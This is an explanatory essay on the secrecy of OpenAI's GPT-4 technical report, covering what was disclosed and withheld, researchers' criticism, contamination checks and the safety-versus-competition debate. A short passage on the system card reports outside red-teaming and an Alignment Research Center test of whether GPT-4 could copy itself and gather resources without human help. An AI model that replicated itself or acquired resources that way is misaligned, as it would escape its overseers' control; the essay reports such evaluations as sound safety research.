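# The r/MachineLearning reaction to the secrecy of the GPT-4 technical report

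## What the GPT-4 report disclosed and what it withheld

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023 along with the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In a technical report, a developer describes its own model without peer review. This report contains dozens of exam scores and a long account of the model's risks, but almost nothing about how OpenAI built it. The company gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding those details. Machine-learning researchers then argued over whether such a document was science and whether safety was a real reason for the secrecy.

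r/MachineLearning, a Reddit forum created in July 2009, is one place where such arguments happen. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, a directory entry, puts its membership at about 3.1 million in 2026 and describes its audience as data scientists and machine-learning engineers. Beginners and people who want to discuss human-level AI have other subreddits. AI Expert Network's *r/MachineLearning*, a short profile, lists the replication of experiments and the release of code among the recurring topics. People with those interests read papers for purposes such as rerunning an experiment or checking whether a gain comes from a new idea or just from a bigger computer. They need reproducibility, the ability of outsiders to repeat the work and get the same result, and a paper with its details missing rules that out. No published account seems to quote the forum's own threads on the GPT-4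 report. The objections that reached print came from named researchers speaking elsewhere.

### What OpenAI used to publish

OpenAI started as a non-profit and promoted itself partly on its openness. In its founding post that December, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and to share any patents with the world. OpenAI went further on an early mission page, writing "We will not keep information private for private benefit", though the same sentence allowed for formal exceptions later.

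A large exception came in February 2019 with GPT-2, when OpenAI held back the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the danger of fake news, spam and impersonation. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger and larger versions, a procedure it called staged release. It published the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then it knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the full model, according to the DeepLearning.AI news item *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

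Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, objected to OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that researchers must be able to replicate extraordinary claims, and that people would take OpenAI's word on GPT-2 only because its earlier open work had earned that trust. OpenAI still disclosed most of the details about the model it withheld, including its 1.5 billion parameters and its training on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

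The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020), disclosed even more and is a fair example of what readers then expected. It described eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers in a network that training adjusts. For each model, it listed the number of layers (96 in the largest), the width of each layer, the batch size and the learning rate.

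"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, listed the sources of the training data and the share drawn from each. Each GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Filtered text from Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web, made up 60% of the mix. Another 22% came from WebText2, an expanded version of the collection that OpenAI had built for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Two collections of books made up 8% each and English Wikipedia 3%. The paper's appendices describe the filter for low-quality pages and the method for removing near-duplicates.

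Brown and colleagues showed how they calculated training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the learning step triples that to six operations. Six times 175 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens is about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need roughly ten years. They also reported that they used Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

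The GPT-3 paper also disclosed a mistake. The team had tried to remove test questions from the training data, because their presence, known as contamination, can inflate a model's score. A bug in the filter left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. The team instead measured the effect, reported the overlap for each test, and dropped or flagged the results they trusted least.

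GPT-3 was still a closed model, meaning that outsiders could use it only through the developer's service. The paper identifies two of its book collections only as Books1 and Books2, and OpenAI kept the weights. *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), a review of the technology, describes access to GPT-3 as limited and available only through an online service. (With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, whether or not the developer publishes the data and the training method.) By 2020, researchers could expect OpenAI to describe a model well enough for others to build something similar, if they had the money. The BLOOM project released an open-access model in 2022 with 176 billion parameters, which is unlikely to be a coincidence given that GPT-3 has 175 billion.

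### Section 2 of the report

OpenAI dealt with all of these matters for GPT-4 in a section of six sentences, "Scope and Limitations of this Technical Report".

The GPT-4 Technical Report opens by limiting its scope to the model's capabilities, limitations and safety properties. It then gives two facts about training that would not have surprised anyone in the field. GPT-4 is a Transformer, a network design from 2017 that earlier GPT models also used, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next token on publicly available data and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer.

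In the sentence that drew criticism, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for giving no further details about the model's design and size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar". The last two words make the list open-ended. OpenAI also put competition first, whereas in 2019 it had justified holding back GPT-2 solely by the risk of misuse.

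In the remaining two sentences, OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and pointed to its system card for some first steps. It also planned to share further technical details with "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". It did not name the third parties, set a date, or promise to publish their advice.

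The GPT-4 report withheld the model's architecture, which is the design of the neural network, including its number of parameters. A researcher who knows the architecture can build a small copy and change one part at a time to see which part produces the gain. Knowing the size would also help explain why GPT-4 beats its predecessor, GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 is ten times larger, the improvement is a result about scale, but if the two are the same size, OpenAI found a better method, which is a more interesting result. Readers cannot tell from the report which is true. The list of contributors includes an "attention architecture lead", so someone at OpenAI was working on how the network relates distant pieces of text to one another, but OpenAI did not publish what came of that work.

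Hardware means the chips and the connections between them. Other laboratories use this information to judge whether their own machines could do the same work, and outsiders use it to estimate cost and energy use. OpenAI thanked Microsoft's Azure cloud service for the infrastructure in the acknowledgements but disclosed almost nothing else about the hardware.

Researchers want to know the training compute because knowing it allows the fairest comparison of two methods. A model trained with ten times the compute may score higher without using a better method. OpenAI published two graphs with compute on the horizontal axis, but showed it only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

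Dataset construction covers which texts the developer used, where they came from, and how it filtered and weighted them. Knowing this lets outsiders check the data for test questions, trace a bias to its source, or find out whether their own writing was included. The report gives a few details about the data elsewhere. Most of it ends in September 2021. OpenAI deliberately added material from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K. It also found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, and left that benchmark out of its results.

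The training method is the procedure used to train the model, including settings that look trivial. Brown and colleagues had specified, for instance, that GPT-3's learning rate rises over the first 375 million tokens and then falls to a tenth of its peak. Getting such settings wrong can produce a worse model even with the right design and data. For GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that training finished in August 2022, about seven months before release, and described part of the later safety training.

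Outsiders immediately began guessing at GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a paper from the same month, criticizes the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture, then tries to estimate the model's size from one of the two graphs. It arrives at on the order of 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens of text, which would make GPT-4 about a hundred times larger than GPT-3. Readers in March 2023 had little better to go on, but the estimate is shaky. It assumes that a scaling formula from 2020 still held and that errors in predicting computer code are comparable to errors in predicting ordinary language. It also requires twenty times more text than the largest training set anyone had reported.

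### What OpenAI did publish

Much of the report covers test results. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly, compared with 75.2% for the best earlier system. It beat systems with benchmark-specific tuning on six of the seven academic benchmarks in OpenAI's main comparison. The report includes poor results too. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard LeetCode programming problems, placed below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests, and scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, the same as GPT-3.5.

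To check the exams for contamination, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the training data for them. It removed the questions that matched, scored the exam again, and reported the lower of the two scores. OpenAI acknowledged that the search could miss a question with slightly different wording, and nobody outside the company could repeat the search without the data.

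More unusual was a forecast. A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI trained small models using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is compute and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI extended the curve to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was very close. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were fairly accurate except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. Knowing that such forecasts can work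 is valuable to anyone planning a very expensive training run, and this is the closest the report comes to a traditional research result. But OpenAI left out the fitted values of a, b and c, so readers can't make the loss forecast for GPT-4 themselves.

"GPT-4 Technical Report" compares the model before and after RLHF, which required disclosing fewer secrets. The average score on the multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, so the model's ability on exams seems to come from the original training. Before RLHF, GPT-4's confidence in an answer matched its chance of being right quite closely, but the match was much worse afterwards.

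OpenAI also described one piece of its safety training, the rule-based reward models, in enough detail that another laboratory could try the technique. Human raters sometimes have vague instructions, and a model trained on their ratings may help with a crime or refuse a harmless question. OpenAI therefore supplemented the raters with GPT-4 itself, used as a classifier. It receives an answer, usually with the request that prompted it, and a set of rules written by people. It then labels the answer as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content, or a safe and helpful reply. Training rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. OpenAI reported that, after all its safety measures, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

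The document ends with the system card, which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards. It covers twelve areas, including privacy, cybersecurity, weapons, false statements and acceleration risk, OpenAI's term for the danger that a release speeds up a race and lowers safety standards. More than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave. The card compares answers from an early version with answers from the version OpenAI launched. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and OpenAI reported the conclusion as "probably not yet". The card does not cover image input or customised versions of the model, and OpenAI warned that it had picked the examples to illustrate particular harms.

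## The criticism that the report was not science

The journalists who covered the reaction in March 2023 quoted Twitter posts and interviews, but apparently never r/MachineLearning. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) does include the forum in its study of about 230,000 posts on generative AI from 39 subreddits between November 2022 and June 2025. It found that posting jumped around the release of GPT-4. Only 5,689 of the posts come from r/MachineLearning, compared with 109,448 from r/ChatGPT, and the results on trust combine the subreddits. The classifier labeled 56,257 posts "unreliability" and 24,407 "opaqueness", so people complained more about mistakes than about secrecy, whereas the researchers who spoke to the press in 2023 were more concerned about secrecy.

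### The charge

William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI and creator of the open-source library PyTorch Lightning, made the fullest version of the argument in an interview with VentureBeat the day after the release. When an academic paper reports a score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, it also gives readers a way to check the score. Falcon said that he and his colleagues post their code, say exactly which data they used, and compare their work with things already public. He said OpenAI's report ran to more than ninety pages and felt like an academic paper, but gave readers no way to validate its benchmarks.

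Falcon objected that OpenAI was "masquerading as research". He said that the company had every right to stop others from copying its models. He also had no objection to a company boasting that its product is ten times faster, since everyone knows to be skeptical of such claims.

Falcon admitted that outsiders couldn't fully replicate OpenAI's earlier work either, but they knew how it was done. Google had published the Transformer design, and RLHF was a known technique, so companies such as Anthropic could reproduce many of OpenAI's results. GPT-4 seemed to use something that nobody outside OpenAI could identify. Falcon guessed that it was a new variant of RLHF, then said that it might just be the data.

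Other researchers were blunter. Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, said it was hard to rely on results she couldn't "verify or replicate". Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quoted her and a tweet from Prithviraj Ammanabrolu of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence: "It's a product. Not science." Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Vice that even the name "technical report" was misleading, because the document had no technical details. *Nature*'s news story *GPT-4 is here* (2023) reported that researchers were excited about the model, but that many were frustrated by the secrecy about its engineering.

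Some of the anger was about the company's name. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, wrote the tweet that did most to spread the news. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, says it spread partly because Schmidt was among the first to point out the paragraph on what OpenAI was withholding. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, reports that Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, didn't mind OpenAI sharing no technical details but wanted it to call itself ClosedAI. A new name would not have addressed Luccioni's criticism.

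Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called the report "a step backwards for science" in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. He argued that without knowing GPT-4's size, design or training data, researchers can't explain why it succeeds or predict where it will fail. After Microsoft described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, Marcus wrote a second essay comparing Microsoft and OpenAI to a crank who demands scientific credit for a great idea while showing only its output. He didn't expect Coca-Cola to publish its formula, but he wouldn't give it scientific credit for a secret advance either.

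Falcon and Marcus both accept that companies may keep trade secrets, so defending OpenAI on that ground doesn't answer their criticism. They dispute whether OpenAI can keep the secret and still collect the credit. A note on the first page of the report, which asks readers to "cite this work as 'OpenAI (2023)'", is some evidence that OpenAI wanted the credit. Nathan Lambert, then at Hugging Face, complained about this in *GPT4*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter. He had no problem with OpenAI releasing the document, but called it "science-washing" to gather citations by using a preprint server to post a paper that no venue would accept.

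### Which scores outsiders could check

Falcon's claim that nobody can validate the benchmarks is too broad. HumanEval, the set of short Python problems, is public. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 67.0% of them, and anyone with access to the service could give it the same problems and count the working programs. OpenAI also released Evals, its software for running such tests, which Lambert called a "limp" effort to trade access to GPT-4 for the community's work. Testing whether GPT-4 writes good Python doesn't require knowing how many parameters it has.

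But a rerun wouldn't test quite the same model. OpenAI measured the 67.0% on GPT-4 before RLHF, whereas customers got the model after RLHF. The exam scores come from three versions of the model: one from 1 March 2023 for most multiple-choice questions, one from 23 February 2023 for written answers, and one from December 2022 for a biology olympiad. If an outsider got a different score, it would be hard to say whether OpenAI had made a mistake or the model had changed.

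OpenAI described its exam procedure in some detail, although Falcon summed up the report's contents as "literally nothing". It used official past papers and commercial practice tests, mostly in pairs. It adjusted its method on one exam of each pair and ran the other once for the final score, which guards against tuning the prompts until the score looks good. The multiple-choice prompts included worked examples from a similar exam, and the appendix prints one of these prompts. One or two paid graders marked each formal essay. Another laboratory could roughly repeat this if it bought the exam materials and hired graders.

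The bar exam result is harder to assess. OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, a Stanford centre for law and computing, ran the test, so it was not an independent check. GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400. The headline claim that this beats about 90% of human candidates depends on who those candidates are. A group with many people retaking the exam after failing it would be easier to beat than a group of first-time candidates. OpenAI's appendix on scoring cites score distributions for the SAT, the Graduate Record Examination, the Advanced Placement exams and others, but none for the bar exam, so readers don't learn which group GPT-4 was compared with.

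Falcon is right about several other results. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy. Human raters preferred its answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts from OpenAI's users. Both results would matter a great deal to someone choosing a model, but outsiders can't check them without the questions.

### The scaling forecast

The forecast of GPT-4's loss is the best reason to call the report science, though its graph shows a real finding but leaves out the quantity that people most want to know. The forecast used the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is training compute and b is negative because loss falls as compute rises.

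OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Call GPT-4's true compute K, and let x be the fraction of it that a smaller model used. Then C = Kx, and the formula becomes:

L = a(Kx)ᵇ + c = (aKᵇ)xᵇ + c

Fitting this curve to points measured from the printed graph gives estimates of b (how quickly the loss falls), c (the part of the loss that never goes away), and the product aKᵇ, but it can't separate a from K. With b at −0.1, for example, the curve would look the same if GPT-4's true compute, K, were a thousand times larger and a were about twice as large. The graph alone therefore can't determine GPT-4's size, which is why the paper that estimated 17 trillion parameters also had to use a scaling formula from 2020.

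Another obstacle is that OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, so no other laboratory can run its own model on the same code and compare the resulting curve with GPT-4's. OpenAI had sensible reasons for this choice. The code is a large body of text that was not in the training data, and loss is a less noisy measure than most others. Using text that has never been public is also about the best protection against contamination.

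The HumanEval forecast is easier to examine, because the problems are public. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the following relationship roughly held:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ

E means the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rates rise towards 100%. The formula only works if the pass rate for every problem is above zero, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. Outsiders could measure the end of this curve by testing GPT-4 itself, but they needed the small models to measure the rest.

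This is more than a marketing chart because OpenAI committed to its forecasts in advance, without using any results from GPT-4's own training run. Such forecasts can fail, and the one for the easiest group of problems partly did. This is a decent reply to Ammanabrolu's "Not science".

This reply would be stronger if OpenAI had published the forecasts when it made them. The report names no public register, and the predictions appeared together with the outcomes. OpenAI also drew a graph for only one of the six groups of problems, the third easiest, and described the other five in a sentence. There is no particular reason to think that OpenAI cheated, but readers have to rely on its honesty, which registering a prediction is supposed to make unnecessary.

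### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

OpenAI's disclosures about contamination count in its favour. It gave a figure for each exam, including some unflattering ones. Its search found 39% of the questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, in the training data. It found 73% for Advanced Placement US history and 100% for the essay section of the Graduate Record Examination, which left no uncontaminated essay questions to rescore. It found no matches for the bar exam, LeetCode or Codeforces.

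OpenAI rescored the exams without the questions it found in GPT-4's training data. If the model had been reciting remembered answers, its scores should have dropped, but the changes were generally small and went up about as often as down. The LSAT score, for example, rose from 163 to 169. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall. The largest drop was in the multiple-choice part of Advanced Placement English literature, from 73% to 60%, but OpenAI had removed 45 of the 55 questions, so the lower score was based on only ten.

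The benchmark scores warrant more caution. A quarter of the HumanEval problems were in the training data. On the remaining problems GPT-4 scored 65.6%, slightly below the 65.8% that OpenAI listed for the best earlier system. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier system's score covers all the problems, but contamination could explain GPT-4's small lead on the full benchmark. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 92.0% after training on part of the benchmark's training set. OpenAI told readers to treat that score as falling between performance on an unfamiliar task and performance after training specifically for the benchmark.

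All of this depends on OpenAI's search for exact matches, which could miss a reworded question. OpenAI also left the answers out of the search, and in some cases the multiple-choice options too. That could produce false positives, for instance when the training data contained a passage but not the exam's question about it. OpenAI didn't check the RLHF data for exam questions, although it thought a match unlikely because that dataset is much smaller. A figure of 0% therefore means that the search found no matches, but the problem could still have been in GPT-4's training data.

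The one good way for outsiders to get around the missing data is to write new questions. GPT-4's training data has a cutoff of September 2021, so it should not include a problem from 2023, though OpenAI noted that a small amount of the data is more recent. But Marcus passed on a warning from Ernest Davis, his co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*, that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. If so, a new question is a reliable test only until the next round of training. After that, a right answer may show only that the question was in the training data. A researcher could avoid this problem by continuing to use one version that has already finished training, but a company that sells access to a model has little reason to keep an old version available for long.

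### Closed models as research evidence

Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing, turned the complaint into a proposed rule that nobody could require researchers to compare their work with a model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible. In April, Willison (2023) quoted her argument that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" and shouldn't become a universal baseline, the reference point that a new method has to beat. The rule would protect a doctoral student from a reviewer who asks why the student's paper doesn't beat GPT-4.

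The rule has had some success. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for computational linguistics conferences, advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no other policy at any research venue on studying closed language models. They also cite surveys that found the use of closed models in research to be common and often growing.

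Their own position is less strict than Rogers's. They hold that whether a closed model is good enough depends on what the researcher wants to show. It is good enough for an existence proof. If the claim is only that some machine can score 298 on a bar exam, one honest demonstration is sufficient, whatever the machine's design. It is also good enough for producing solutions that people can check separately, such as a working program. Lambert had made a similar point about GPT-4 in 2023, when he called the report "a dud from a scientific perspective" but said that confirmation of the model's existence made it much easier to reproduce. Knowing that something is possible helps a laboratory decide whether to spend millions trying.

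Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model sufficient "only in principle" for measuring how well a model performs, comparing it with others, or explaining its behaviour from its outputs. One obstacle is that the model changes. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the comparison. A company could fix this by letting users choose an exact version and guaranteeing access to it for a reasonable period, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that does both and gives adequate assurances.

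Another obstacle is that customers test a whole service rather than the language model alone. The service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and any of these can change the answer. If a chatbot improves at arithmetic, outsiders can't tell whether the company trained a better model or connected a calculator. GPT-3 was closed too, but OpenAI originally offered it without such additions, so people knew they were testing the model itself.

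The text of an answer also leaves out the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, which researchers use to measure its confidence. Asking the model to state its confidence isn't a substitute, because the number it writes may not match those probabilities. The GPT-4 report used such probabilities to show that RLHF made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, and someone who receives only text can't repeat that measurement.

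Open-weight models solve most of these problems, since anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy and run it unchanged. But Michaelov and colleagues note that studying a model's inner workings may still require its data or training code. GPT-4's weights alone would not have settled the argument over contamination either, because searching for test questions requires the training data.

Researchers often use closed models anyway, even when an open one would do nearly as well. Pessianzadeh and colleagues needed software to sort their Reddit posts into trust and distrust, so they tested candidates on posts that people had already labelled. They chose OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, over RoBERTa, an open-weight model from 2019 that scored 0.77 after they trained it on their own labelled posts. Other researchers can still compare GPT-5.1's labels with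 the human ones, but they can repeat the full sorting with the same model only while OpenAI keeps that version available.

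## Whether safety justified the secrecy

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for the secrecy "as the competitive side". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build, and many companies wanted to build the same thing. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, published the day after the release, reports that Sutskever expected safety to become a stronger reason. He expected models to become so powerful that someone who wanted to do great harm with them could do it easily, which would give developers good reason not to disclose them.

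Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He had been thinking along these lines for years. In March 2024 OpenAI published a 2016 email in which he told Elon Musk, another co-founder, that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup". In the longer extract that VentureBeat printed, Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". The email is evidence against the theory that OpenAI thought of secrecy only after ChatGPT began to make money.

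Sutskever was more explicit in a talk at Stanford, which Stanford eCorner transcribed as *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He said the argument for openness is that it keeps power from concentrating among the people who build AI. But he also described a future system that could create a biological research laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and running the experiments. He thought open-sourcing was great at low levels of capability but would be obviously irresponsible at some higher level. The interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its research for this reason or because it needed money. Sutskever replied that current models weren't capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that the field was "in the competitive phase".

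### A description is not a set of weights

Most of Sutskever's argument is about open-sourcing models, but most critics were asking for a description of GPT-4. Someone who has a description but not the weights still has to gather the data, rent the chips and train the model. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail without releasing its weights.

Both sides blurred the difference between releasing a model and describing how it was made. Vice complained in its headline that GPT-4 was "closed source", and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model a few weeks earlier had already started an argument about open-source AI. Sutskever did address descriptions once, as reported in Fortune's article on the GPT-4 launch (Kahn, 2023). He thought safety would eventually require limits on information about how developers create their models, but he gave competition as the main reason for the current secrecy.

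The distinction matters most for misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reported that testers looking for information about weapons sometimes saved several hours by using GPT-4 instead of a search engine, although its answers were often vague or wrong. OpenAI thought the model would be most useful to individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training. Such people couldn't build GPT-4 from architectural details such as layer widths, but they could subscribe to it. Having the weights would help them more, because they could run the model without OpenAI's monitoring and try to undo its safety training. OpenAI acknowledged that this training changes the model's behavior but not its underlying capabilities.

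Misuse is a poor reason to withhold a description of GPT-4, though it is a good reason to withhold the weights. Only well-funded companies and governments could have done much with a description, so the safety argument for withholding it has to be about them.

### The argument from racing

If a rival learned how OpenAI built GPT-4 and caught up six months sooner, OpenAI would have less time to test its next model before it started losing customers, and the rival would be under the same pressure. On this view, a trade secret can make everyone safer even if the company keeps it for the money. OpenAI's commercial interest in secrecy doesn't make the argument wrong.

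OpenAI claimed to worry about acceleration risk, which its system card described as falling safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and the earlier arrival of more powerful AI. It recruited forecasters with good competition records and asked how changes to the GPT-4 launch, such as its timing, its publicity or the way OpenAI sold access, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

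OpenAI did neither, as far as anyone can tell. It wrote that acceleration risk was one reason it had already spent six months on safety work, but it didn't explain why it rejected six more. It did explain its doubts about quiet publicity, saying recent launches had shown that this has limited effect when a product gives many people a new ability. That is reasonable, since ChatGPT became famous without much promotion. But several OpenAI researchers gave interviews to Fortune on the day GPT-4 launched, which suggests the company wasn't trying to avoid attention.

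OpenAI does not present withholding technical details as a way to reduce acceleration risk anywhere in the card. The closest it comes is listing "tacit knowledge transfer between scientists" among the factors that can speed up AI development. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by working together, so a company protects it mainly by keeping its staff, and cutting details from a technical report does little to help. OpenAI also expected GPT-4 to affect international stability mostly by raising demand for competing products in other countries. A government that sees GPT-4 pass a bar exam may want its own model even without knowing GPT-4's architecture, though secrecy could still slow its efforts to build one.

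OpenAI turned down a delay that would have cost it sales and chose secrecy, which protected them. This looks bad, but it doesn't show that secrecy was useless for safety.

Some commenters on a forum for people worried about AI risk made a better case for the secrecy than OpenAI had. One welcomed it as a step that reduced risk and might become a norm among developers, but doubted that most of the details would stay hidden for even three months. Another said outsiders could guess a good deal from the references and the list of contributors, but that a guess is a weak basis for spending a billion dollars. Publishing exact formulas, and especially a list of what had failed, might have helped a new competitor enter the race months or years sooner.

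These commenters differed most from OpenAI's critics in hoping that secrecy would become a norm. William Falcon, who had accused OpenAI of "masquerading as research", called the secrecy a "bad precedent" in the same VentureBeat interview. Both he and the commenters expected other companies to copy OpenAI, but they disagreed about whether this would be good.

### The case that secrecy made GPT-4 less safe

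Ben Schmidt, the Nomic AI executive whose tweet spread the news, argued that people need to know what is in the training data to decide where they should not use the model. He told The Verge that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car whose training included no snow. He also thought OpenAI's earlier choices gave little reason for trust. OpenAI had picked GPT-2's web pages by Reddit upvotes, then used that collection as a standard for filtering GPT-3's data. Schmidt's company had mapped a public recreation of the GPT-2 collection, and awful material was easy to find in it. Neither he nor his readers knew whether OpenAI had filtered similar material out of GPT-3's data.

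Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics Program at Santa Clara University, argued in Fast Company Middle East's *Critics denounce a lack of transparency around GPT-4's tech* that researchers who know what is in a dataset can also point out what is missing from it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused OpenAI of "willfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies". According to Gizmodo, she traced the problem back to 2017.

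Others didn't believe the safety reason. Catherine Flick, who studies computing and social responsibility at De Montfort University, called it a "cop-out". Li, in *LLMs, Innovation, and Capitalism*, blames capitalism for the closing of AI research. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, tweeted that OpenAI was doing nothing that others with resources couldn't do, and was "just protecting their place in the market". Riedl's two claims are somewhat in tension, since a secret that any rich laboratory can work out protects a market only for a while. But if he was right that others could do the same work, secrecy also gained little time for safety.

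Schmidt suspected another motive, avoiding lawsuits. Artists were suing Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose training set was public, so people could check whether their own pictures were in it. Hiding the training data makes such a lawsuit harder to bring. Andres Guadamuz, who researches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, also thought the secrecy might be a legal defence and expected it to become standard.

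When The Verge asked about legal liability, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material. Safety doesn't explain well why OpenAI wouldn't name even the broad sources of GPT-4's data, when it had named GPT-3's. Fear of lawsuits would explain it, though Sutskever's silence isn't an admission.

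### Size, hardware, compute, data and method

OpenAI gave its two reasons for the withheld items as a group, so readers can't tell which reason applies to which item. The items differ a lot in who could use them.

Publishing the number of parameters would do little harm. A criminal has no use for it. A rival would learn roughly how large a model to build, but OpenAI had already revealed part of that when Jakub Pachocki, one of its researchers, told Fortune that GPT-4's increased size seemed to be part of the reason for its better accuracy. The number isn't very useful to an auditor either, since it doesn't show where the model fails. The rest of the architecture is more sensitive, because if OpenAI had found a better way to connect the parts of the network, publishing it would have helped every competitor.

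Disclosing the hardware would be no more dangerous, although a rival could use it to estimate the price of catching up. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face complained to Vice that the report omitted GPT-4's environmental impact and the hours of human labour. The environmental impact is a good reason to disclose the hardware, but it has little to do with whether GPT-4 is safe to use.

OpenAI could have published rounded figures. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of May 2024 required only one significant figure for compute, energy use and the number of chips. GPT-4 scored zero on all three, and got a point for hardware only because OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the owner. Figures rounded that much would have been enough to compare GPT-4 with other models, without revealing to rivals how to keep a long training run from failing.

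Even a rounded compute figure has some strategic value, because it tells a rival what GPT-4's results cost. But outsiders could make a rough estimate without OpenAI's help. One commenter on the AI-risk forum started from a figure of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, attributed to a JP Morgan note, and assumed that they ran for 90 days at half of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second:

25,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

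That is about a hundred times GPT-3's training compute. The chip count and the length of the run were guesses, but a company deciding whether to compete didn't need a much more precise estimate.

The best safety argument about compute favours disclosure. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that predicting the abilities of future models is important for safety, and that it hoped registering such predictions would become a common goal in the field. Other people can't use GPT-4 to improve their forecasts if they don't know how much compute went into it. Disclosing the figure would help both forecasters and competitors, so OpenAI faced a trade-off, and it didn't explain how it decided.

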